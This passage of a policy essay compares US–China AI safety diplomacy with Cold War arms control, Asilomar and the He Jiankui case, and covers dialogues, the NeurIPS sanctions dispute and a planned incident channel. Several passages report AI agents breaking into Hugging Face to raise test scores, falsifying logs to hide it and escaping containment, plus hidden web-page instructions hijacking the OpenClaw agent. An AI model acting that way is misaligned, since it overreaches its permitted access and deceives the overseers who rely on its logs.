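Cultural explanations need the most care. Liang Fang of Concordia AI told the New York Times that Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity and regards everything, including AI, as part of nature. On this view technology is a companion, and the Western story of a creature turning on its maker seems foreign. This view may influence which metaphors people find natural, but if it determined how worried they were, Huang would hardly have wondered about angels and devils in 2015. Chinese scientists, regulators and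 company managers share a culture but differ considerably in how concerned they are. The official framework also changed more in two years than Chinese ideas about nature probably did. The high estimates of extinction risk that AI Impacts got from researchers educated in Asia don't fit a cultural explanation well either.

Americans with no tradition of heavenly unity can sound much the same. President Trump and the head of Nvidia both dismissed the September warnings. In any country, an official who wants growth and the head of a company that sells the technology have reasons to doubt bad news, and those reasons seem enough to explain the doubt here.

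### Which ideas came from abroad

Some of the institutions clearly followed foreign examples. CnAISDA would probably not exist in its present form without the British and American institutes, and Singer and colleagues treat it as a case of ideas about safety spreading between political systems without a treaty. Zhou announced his 45-degree rule soon after METR published a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other, so he may have borrowed the idea. Z.ai restricted its hacking model four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. It may have copied Anthropic, or made the same decision because it faced the same problem.

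Other ideas originated in China. Zhang's criticism of neural networks is part of his account of three generations of AI, the last of which is supposed to combine the rules of early programs with the learning of later ones. Model registration, the concern with social stability, and the habit of turning parts of non-binding documents into rules all grew out of China's long experience of regulating the internet.

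A domestic scare also helped draw attention to the risks of AI agents. Early in 2026 many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate their computers. In March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the state security ministry published a guide to using OpenClaw, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on one social network (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

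It is often impossible to separate home-grown ideas from imported ones. Huang ended his 2015 article with his own Classical Chinese translation of a sentence by Alan Turing about how much there is to be done. His 2021 paper divides the risks roughly as earlier Western researchers had. He became interested without a visit from an American, but he had read what people elsewhere had written.

Foreign accidents seem to have influenced Chinese regulators more than foreign arguments did. Warnings about machines that escape human control had been available in Chinese for years, yet officials treated the danger as remote until American AI agents broke into real companies. Without the earlier discussion, they might have seen those break-ins as ordinary hacking. Chinese researchers who had followed the foreign debate could explain why an agent that attacks a website to improve its test score is a different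 kind of problem from a criminal who does so for money. Contact between scientists is therefore useful even when it doesn't change a government's mind, because it prepares people to understand an accident when it happens.

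## What nuclear physics and gene editing show about contact between scientists

Physicists and biologists tried to influence foreign governments and colleagues decades before AI researchers did. Physicists argued with Soviet colleagues about missile defence, and American experts told the Soviet Union how to lock its nuclear weapons. Biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist ignored an international consensus against gene-edited babies. In each case it helps to ask who met, what idea they passed on, how it reached someone with the power to act, and what would have happened anyway. The last question is the hardest, and people who cite these cases in favour of engagement often skip it.

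### An argument against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, according to Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The conferences also led to smaller meetings, including those of a Soviet–American study group that HSFK, a German peace research institute, traces to a suggestion at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. It became known as the Doty group, after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, and lasted until 1975.

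In the early 1960s some American experts concluded that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, could make war more likely. As a simplified example, suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. The surviving 200 could still devastate the attacker, so neither country dares to strike. If both then build defences that can stop 200 warheads, whoever strikes first escapes retaliation, and in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other. To be sure of getting 200 warheads through those defences, a country would need 400 to survive an attack, and so 2,000 in total. The defences would therefore also speed up the arms race.

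Political scientists call the people who developed this argument an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that this community was American at first. Its ideas became the basis of the US negotiating position and spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries wrote them into the ABM Treaty of 1972. The community contained several factions, so experts may not need to agree on everything to be influential. It was also unusually well connected. Evangelista (2023) lists Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Bundy soon became national security adviser, and Kissinger held the post when the treaty was negotiated.

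Soviet scientists took longer to persuade. The Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that month, but he was more sympathetic later in the year, a change that two Americans who knew him credited to further informal meetings. Rani takes most of this evidence from Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the main history of how such networks influenced Soviet policy. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) recalls that the Americans also made a simpler argument in 1964, that anti-ballistic missiles would not work against a determined adversary. A Soviet scientist could accept this without adopting American nuclear theory.

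Some of the Soviet participants had personal or institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, or to the commission that handled arms control, and Evangelista thinks respect for scientists gave them privileged access. The government also followed the meetings. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against it, and Soviet leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group.

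In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. He was reporting to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on a movement he had helped to lead, so he had reason to overstate its influence.

### Would Moscow have agreed anyway?

By June 1967, Soviet leaders were hearing the argument from American officials as well as through Pugwash. At a summit that month in Glassboro, New Jersey, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes Kosygin as "bemused". A Soviet scientist who had already accepted the argument could have helped him understand it.

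The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. Adler's list includes America's technological lead, the Soviet wish to be recognised as an equal of the United States, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy. Some Soviet leaders may also have lost faith in ABMs. Rani thinks it about as likely that they had given up on the technology and would have agreed to limits without the scientists as that they still had hopes for it and the scientists' concerns were crucial. There is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told their leaders. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences' privacy makes them hard to study.

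American motives were mixed as well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns that governments often use arms talks to gain an advantage over a rival, so talks don't prove that the two sides are cooperating. Local opposition also helped bring about limits on missile defence. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), Frank von Hippel describes how the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. After residents objected, Congress began to listen to scientists who had been criticising the system for years, and President Nixon eventually traded it for limits on the Soviet one.

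The treaty did not end the arms race either. It allowed each country two ABM sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty had little direct effect on the risk of war, and mattered more because it improved relations and made later agreements easier.

One historian of arms control who read the case study worried that Rani had picked Pugwash because it succeeded, which would make it weak evidence about ordinary meetings. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such meetings can achieve at their best. Rani estimates a roughly even chance that Pugwash, the best case, tipped a decision that leaders were already inclined to make. That is a much weaker claim than that scientists talked two superpowers out of an arms race, but it could still justify a few conferences, which cost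 very little compared with a missile system.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. American officials became interested after they visited NATO bases in 1960 and found nuclear-armed aircraft with very little protection against theft or misuse. President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

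Americans wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that Soviet leaders did not want. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American experts also discussed it with Soviet counterparts. They mainly conveyed the principle, which Soviet engineers could apply to their own weapons without seeing an American design.

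Hardly anyone had to be persuaded, because a Soviet leader had as much reason as an American president to want sole control of his weapons. For the same reason, the Soviet Union would probably have developed coded locks eventually. It already kept warheads under strict central control, and the idea is simple. The American explanations may have saved some years, which could have mattered a great deal in the 1960s, but nobody has shown how many years they saved.

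American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began exchanging visits in the 1990s, and the Chinese asked for help with locks for nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused. RAND thinks a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered cooperation. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. By the 1990s the best locks were deep inside the warhead, so explaining them usefully might have revealed how American weapons worked. Americans also suspected China of stealing warhead designs, and the exchanges ended amid those accusations. A safety measure is easier to share while it is still a simple idea than after engineers have built it into a secret design.

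### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to use it on a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off the riskiest kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

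In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. Most were biologists from the United States and other rich countries. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments.

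An agreement among 150 people became rules in many countries because governments paid for most of the research. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations, and universities that ignored them could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried an unapproved gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Britain set up its own system, and many other countries adapted the American or British rules.

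The Asilomar meeting left out many people its decisions would affect. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Those scientists may not have known the details and could not have stopped the programme, and a norm among scientists did not restrain a government that wanted the research it forbade.

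Nobody knows how many accidents the pause prevented. The epidemics biologists had feared never came, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, once the work looked safer than expected. Without Asilomar, governments would probably have acted later and perhaps more harshly. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, partly because the NIH already had rules. People who think scientists should regulate themselves can see this as a success, but a critic could say the biologists had prevented a democratic decision.

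### He Jiankui and the colleagues who knew

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations. He had already had contact with foreign scientists and their ideas about ethics. He had a doctorate from Rice University in Texas, had worked at Stanford, and had attended an American meeting about the ethics of gene editing. He had also written an article proposing ethical principles for the field. A journal published it as the news broke and later retracted it.

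An international summit in Washington in December 2015, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade it, but the penalties were weak. A 2017 report from the US National Academies accepted that trials of embryo editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions, which a determined scientist could read as encouragement.

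Several American scientists knew of He's plans or of the pregnancy before the announcement, and some told him they disapproved. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that one, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, asked not to be kept informed, though he remained an adviser. Stanford investigated three of its staff, cleared them of taking part, and said they had raised concerns with He. But none of those who knew is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. They may have thought the conversations were confidential or that He had the necessary approvals, and no international body existed to receive such a report.

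More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day of the births becoming public, and He's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Although the earlier statements did not protect the twins, they probably helped make the condemnation swift and may have discouraged imitators. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced similar plans, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called them premature.

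He Jiankui's case shows most clearly why engagement shouldn't be measured by the texts it produces. The scientists' academies had agreed on the norm, and He knew about it. But no one with authority over his clinic learned of the experiment in time, and the foreigners who knew about it could have told the people who had that authority.

### What the successes had in common

| | Missile defence | Locks for Soviet weapons | Recombinant DNA | Gene-edited babies |
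|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had to be persuaded | Leaders of two governments | Leaders of one government | A small research field | Anyone with a suitable laboratory and clinic |
| Contact beforehand | Yes, for years | Some | Yes, close | Yes, close |
| Route to a decision | Scientists and officials | Officials and experts | Research funders | None that anyone used |
| Reason to comply | Treaty that satellites could help check | Self-interest | Loss of grants | Weak penalties until after the births |

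In a small field, a letter can reach nearly everyone, and colleagues notice who ignores it. But by 2018 gene editing was cheap enough that one team could do what the rest of the profession opposed. Early contact matters because trust takes time, and the American physicists could not have built the relationships they needed in the months before the treaty talks. However, He Jiankui also had close foreign contacts, so contact is useful only if people can act on what they learn from it.

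Access to leaders is harder to judge. *The paradox of state strength*, also by Evangelista, finds that campaigners for disarmament became freer but less effective after the Soviet system began to loosen in 1989. In a highly centralised state, scientists who can reach the leaders may achieve more than they would in a democracy, where they compete with many other groups. That might be a reason to engage Chinese scientists, but Evangelista asks whether they have the access that Soviet physicists had, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it. As with the China AI Safety and Development Association, outsiders don't know enough to answer.

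Enforcement seems to matter most when a precaution requires people to give something up. Soviet leaders already wanted control over their own weapons, so they needed no inspector. Biologists gave up some experiments for a while, and the later rules didn't depend on their goodwill because those who broke them risked losing their grants.

### Where machine learning differs

The physicists at Pugwash could discuss strategy without revealing how to build a warhead. Much of what AI researchers need to discuss, such as how a new model deceived its testers, belongs to companies that treat it as a trade secret. The Asilomar biologists mostly worked in universities, and they met a year before the founding of Genentech, the first big company in the field. If they had waited until their laboratories had investors and competitors, the pause would have been much harder to arrange. Frontier AI laboratories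 already have investors and competitors, and they don't depend on research grants. China's regulator has leverage closer to the NIH's than any American federal agency does, because companies there need its approval before they offer a model to the public. So far it has used that power mainly for purposes other than safety.

There are also more developers to persuade. The ABM Treaty needed only the United States and the Soviet Union to sign, but an agreement on AI between the United States and China would also have to bind a dozen or more companies, and developers in other countries could ignore it. As the cost of a given capability falls, AI will become less like missile defence and more like gene editing, where one incautious team can break a norm that every other team follows.

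AI models are harder to control because they can be copied. Satellites can photograph a missile site, and biologists can grow dangerous genes in bacteria that die outside the laboratory, but an open-weight model can spread to thousands of computers in a day. Some nuclear weapons have locks that disable them after a few wrong codes, whereas someone who downloads a model can keep a spare copy and try to remove its safeguards as often as they like. Training a frontier model is easier to monitor because it still takes large data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Limits of the kind in the ABM Treaty would therefore suit training better than released models.

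Evangelista points out that Chinese and American scientists deal with each other far more than Soviet and American scientists did, so talks about arms control are not so "special". The same is true in machine learning, where Chinese and American researchers write papers together and work in the same laboratories. Another general conference would therefore add much less than Pugwash did in 1957. Regular, private discussions of loss of control over AI are still uncommon among people who can reach company heads or ministers, although AI scientists have begun dialogues of their own.

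The greatest difference may be what each side would have to give up. Soviet leaders accepted limits on a defence that may never have worked, while AI already earns companies billions of dollars and governments expect it to make their countries stronger. Pugwash and Asilomar are weak precedents for persuading a government to abandon something so valuable, but better ones for narrower requests, such as keeping test agents off the internet. A control that stops every research job within seconds, like the one OpenAI built after its agents escaped, is closer to the nuclear locks, because an American engineer could explain the principle to a Chinese laboratory without revealing how any model works, and the laboratory would have its own reasons to want one.

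## Present channels between national research communities

Chinese and American machine learning researchers meet at conferences, write papers together, hold private dialogues and contribute to large international reports. In 2026 their governments also began regular talks about AI. These channels have produced plenty of text, but it is much harder to find a laboratory or government that acted differently because of it.

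### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A track-two dialogue brings together scientists or other experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. The best known in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started in October 2023. The university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five sessions up to 2026. At each, invited scientists and policy experts meet, usually for a few days, and then publish a joint statement.

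The signatories of the first statement, from Oxford, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Yao, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing the following March, the participants agreed on red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says these would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory in both Beijing and Venice.

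The Venice session, in September 2024, was about enforcing those red lines. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes three proposals:

- National safety authorities would prepare for emergencies together, with registers of models, incident reports and tripwires (warning signs that oblige somebody to act).
- Before deploying a model above a set level of capability, its developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, and independent auditors would check it.
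- Researchers would develop ways for one state to verify what developers, and perhaps other states, claim about their AI.

Hinton and more than 20 others signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, according to Yicai's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. The statement repeated the call for red lines and also called for research on systems that are safe by design, as Concordia AI reports. The London declaration of 2026 dealt with the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

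No leading developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety, and nobody enforces the red lines. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, which looks very much like the deception that the Beijing participants wanted to rule out. A separate public appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but by late November they were not close to an agreement.

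The closest thing to a result is the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced two years after Venice. Xue Lan took part in the Venice session and advises China's State Council, so he could have suggested the idea to officials. But the accidents of summer 2026 gave both governments an obvious reason to want such a channel, and nobody has shown that the Venice statement contributed.

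Private meetings can also have effects that never appear in a statement. The organisers could look for them now, while people remember the meetings, by asking each participant who runs a laboratory or institute to promise one change and report on it at the next session.

### Reports with a hundred contributors

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a common set of facts. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advisers from over 30 countries. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The idea came out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that governments then had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical realities.

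The United States backed the first edition but not the second. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio, who chairs the report, as saying that the US commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign. He called this largely symbolic, and the science is the same without an American signature. But the refusal makes the second edition less useful in an argument between governments, because an American official can now say that Washington never endorsed it.

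Other researchers use the report. Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, took from it their list of capabilities that could lead to loss of control. It would be better evidence of influence if a government changed a rule, or a developer changed a test, and cited the report as the reason.

The Singapore Consensus on research priorities more directly involves the people who build models. Singapore hosted the first meeting in April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the European Union also took part. Everyone contributed as an individual rather than for an employer. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot,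 Z.ai or xAI, and no American official.

All four founders of the International Dialogues sit on its 14-member steering committee, and so does Xue. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two projects is only partly independent.

The new edition adds a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand misuse and failures of AI, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, drawing on what developers already do. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent while it is working. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco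 could apply these two principles next week, unlike the contents of most joint statements.

OpenAI's conduct that month shows that a company can fail to follow a document its own employee worked on. The document's priorities include confining agents to controlled environments to contain their mistakes. Yet about a week after the meeting ended, OpenAI let its test continue despite the first warning of the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI employee on the list may have had nothing to do with that test. ByteDance set up its safety department about five months after the meeting, but no public evidence connects the two.

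### How NeurIPS nearly lost its Chinese authors

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, based in San Diego, published the handbook for that year's conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes a clause that extended the ban to anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" such an organisation.

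Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the clause named the US Treasury's main blacklist, which includes about 873 Chinese entities. But the handbook linked to a search tool that also covers milder restrictions. One of these only stops Americans from investing in certain companies, which has little to do with reviewing a paper. Press reports named Huawei, SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies that could no longer submit, but disagreed about which American list barred them.

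The rule may also have been stricter than the law required. In 2004 the Treasury clarified that journals could provide ordinary peer review and copy-editing to authors in embargoed countries, though heavy rewriting or co-authorship might still count as a prohibited service. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist in London, said in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that he wanted the handbook to state whether the organisers had asked for an exemption.

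The China Computer Federation condemned the rule on 25 March. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Chinese universities often use that list to judge a researcher's record, so removal would have made a NeurIPS paper worth much less to a young scientist. The Chinese Association of Automation announced a similar boycott the next day.

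Individual researchers protested too, not only Chinese official bodies. Two at Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, a contributor to the Singapore Consensus, refused to review any papers, although the rule did not affect her.

On 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook, NeurIPS apologised. It explained on *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) that a misunderstanding with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool covering far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. It corrected the link and the wording. According to The Wire China, the remaining restriction was meant to cover only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

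The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for scientists and engineers, announced the same day that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count 2026 NeurIPS papers in its evaluations. CAST kept this policy after the apology but explained its terms, as reported in udn's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Researchers may submit papers and may attend with other funding. NeurIPS papers from before 2026 still count automatically. Researchers with a 2026 paper can ask the relevant scientific society to assess it, and CAST will follow the society's verdict. CAST will decide later about papers from 2027 onwards.

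CAST also said that it would attach no political or moral meaning to anyone's decision to submit. But a Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that colleagues would consider it "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. Another could not decide whether to submit, because his co-authors worked for institutions and companies with different constraints. Meanwhile, national scientific bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more competitive.

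NeurIPS 2026 runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and a datasets track has a chair from Ant Group, so Chinese institutions have not left altogether. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, but gave no figures by country, so the increase does not show whether Chinese participation changed. The number of accepted papers from China would be a better measure. By one analysis, China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. NeurIPS does not seem to have published a comparable count for 2026 ahead of the conference.

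A link in a handbook put these channels at risk. The 2020 impact statement requirement reached authors in both countries only because both groups submitted papers to NeurIPS. If Chinese authors move to Chinese conferences, a new rule, such as one on reporting failed safety tests, will reach only half of the field. Some researchers want the foundation to leave the United States. Moving would reduce its exposure to American sanctions, but it would not stop a Chinese association from withdrawing funding.

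The reversal also shows that researchers have some power over a conference. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025 and relies on volunteers to review them. For the 2026 workshops alone, it invited 1,021 reviewers and got 353. It is already short of reviewers and would struggle if it lost many more.

### Joint papers and difficult journeys

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, according to The Wire China. She found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019, and that joint papers have since fallen as a share of the total. She sees research splitting into two clusters, one around each country.

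The share of papers that two countries write together can fall even as the number rises. Suppose their researchers write 1,000 of 10,000 papers together, and some years later 1,200 of 20,000. The share has dropped from 10 to 6 per cent, although they have written 200 more joint papers. Chinese research has grown fast enough for this to matter. Lead authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science publisher, released in 2025, double the 2020 level.

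People in the field nevertheless describe a loss of contact between researchers in the United States and China. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and says colleagues wonder whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university now finds hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Both mention fear of scrutiny, a legacy of the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. These are personal impressions, and Ren's is hard to reconcile with Bucknall and colleagues' finding that China was the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Safety may be an exception, or the decline may be too recent to appear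 in their data.

Travel is difficult in both directions. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese scientists. The Standard reported that China barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes Iranians so long.

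Holding the conference in three cities lets authors attend in Sydney or Paris without entering the United States, but it also makes chance meetings less likely. The conversations that pass on habits such as recording near misses mostly happen in corridors, and a doctoral student from Beijing who presents in Sydney won't run into an OpenAI engineer who chose Atlanta.

### An official dialogue inside the trade talks

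The American and Chinese governments held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested keeping chip disputes out of the dialogue to improve the atmosphere. Instead, the two sides held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore easily interrupt the dialogue.

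After the leaders' summit in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "SI" (for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI".

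Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the next meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. No written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

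The leaders could have put their oral understanding on military AI in writing. On the same day, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). An oral understanding is easier to deny than a written one, and a junior officer cannot look it up.

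The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither government seems to have said whether they exchanged testing methods, whether the incident channel is open, or who would answer it. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "whoever wins SI wins". His administration had tightened China's access to advanced chips four days earlier. So far the dialogue has produced meetings and announcements. The first real evidence of changed conduct would be one government warning the other about an accident it could have kept quiet.

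### What an incident channel needs

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese website the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the incident would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

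Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report accidents. Without a comprehensive federal reporting rule, the US government might have nothing to pass on.

Even an honest government can report only what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a power company in Guangdong, Washington could not have told Beijing during those nine days that the attack was an accident, and Beijing might have concluded that it was deliberate. A hotline is much more useful if laboratories watch their own agents closely. OpenAI's automated monitor, which caught the escape in September, would have helped diplomats more than a better hotline.

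Some people want rules as well as a direct line, and take the Incidents at Sea Agreement as their model. Under the agreement, American and Soviet warships kept out of each other's formations, used agreed signals and did not simulate attacks on each other. Each navy gave notice of dangerous exercises, and officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. Under an AI version, laboratories might keep agents in training away from hospitals, power grids and military networks in any country, and engineers from both countries might review the year's accidents together. However, an AI accident may leave traces only in a company's private records, whereas captains in the 1970s could see a near collision.

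China has also stopped using such channels when they were most needed. It has had a maritime safety agreement with the United States since 1998, but cancelled talks under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The following February it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information. A channel that technical staff use every month for minor problems would probably last longer than one reserved for crises.

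Mutual recognition would go further, because each country would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. That needs more trust than the two governments have. They could begin by running the same test on the same open-weight model, so that neither would have to give the other access. If American testers found that the model helped with 20 per cent of hacking tasks and Chinese testers found that it helped with 60 per cent, they would learn that one method was missing something. Access to unreleased models is a problem even between allies. Until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

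That month about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). They want the register to become public eventually so that an engineer in any country could learn from it, which a private line between Washington and Beijing would not allow. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He sees the recent accidents mainly as engineering failures, but airlines found a register of such failures useful.

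### Researchers outside the two powers

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and it has since become a 29-country body. The United States is unlikely to join, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The organisation could spread safety practices along with Chinese models, or it could mainly help sell the models. A budget for testing the models in the countries that use them would suggest the former.

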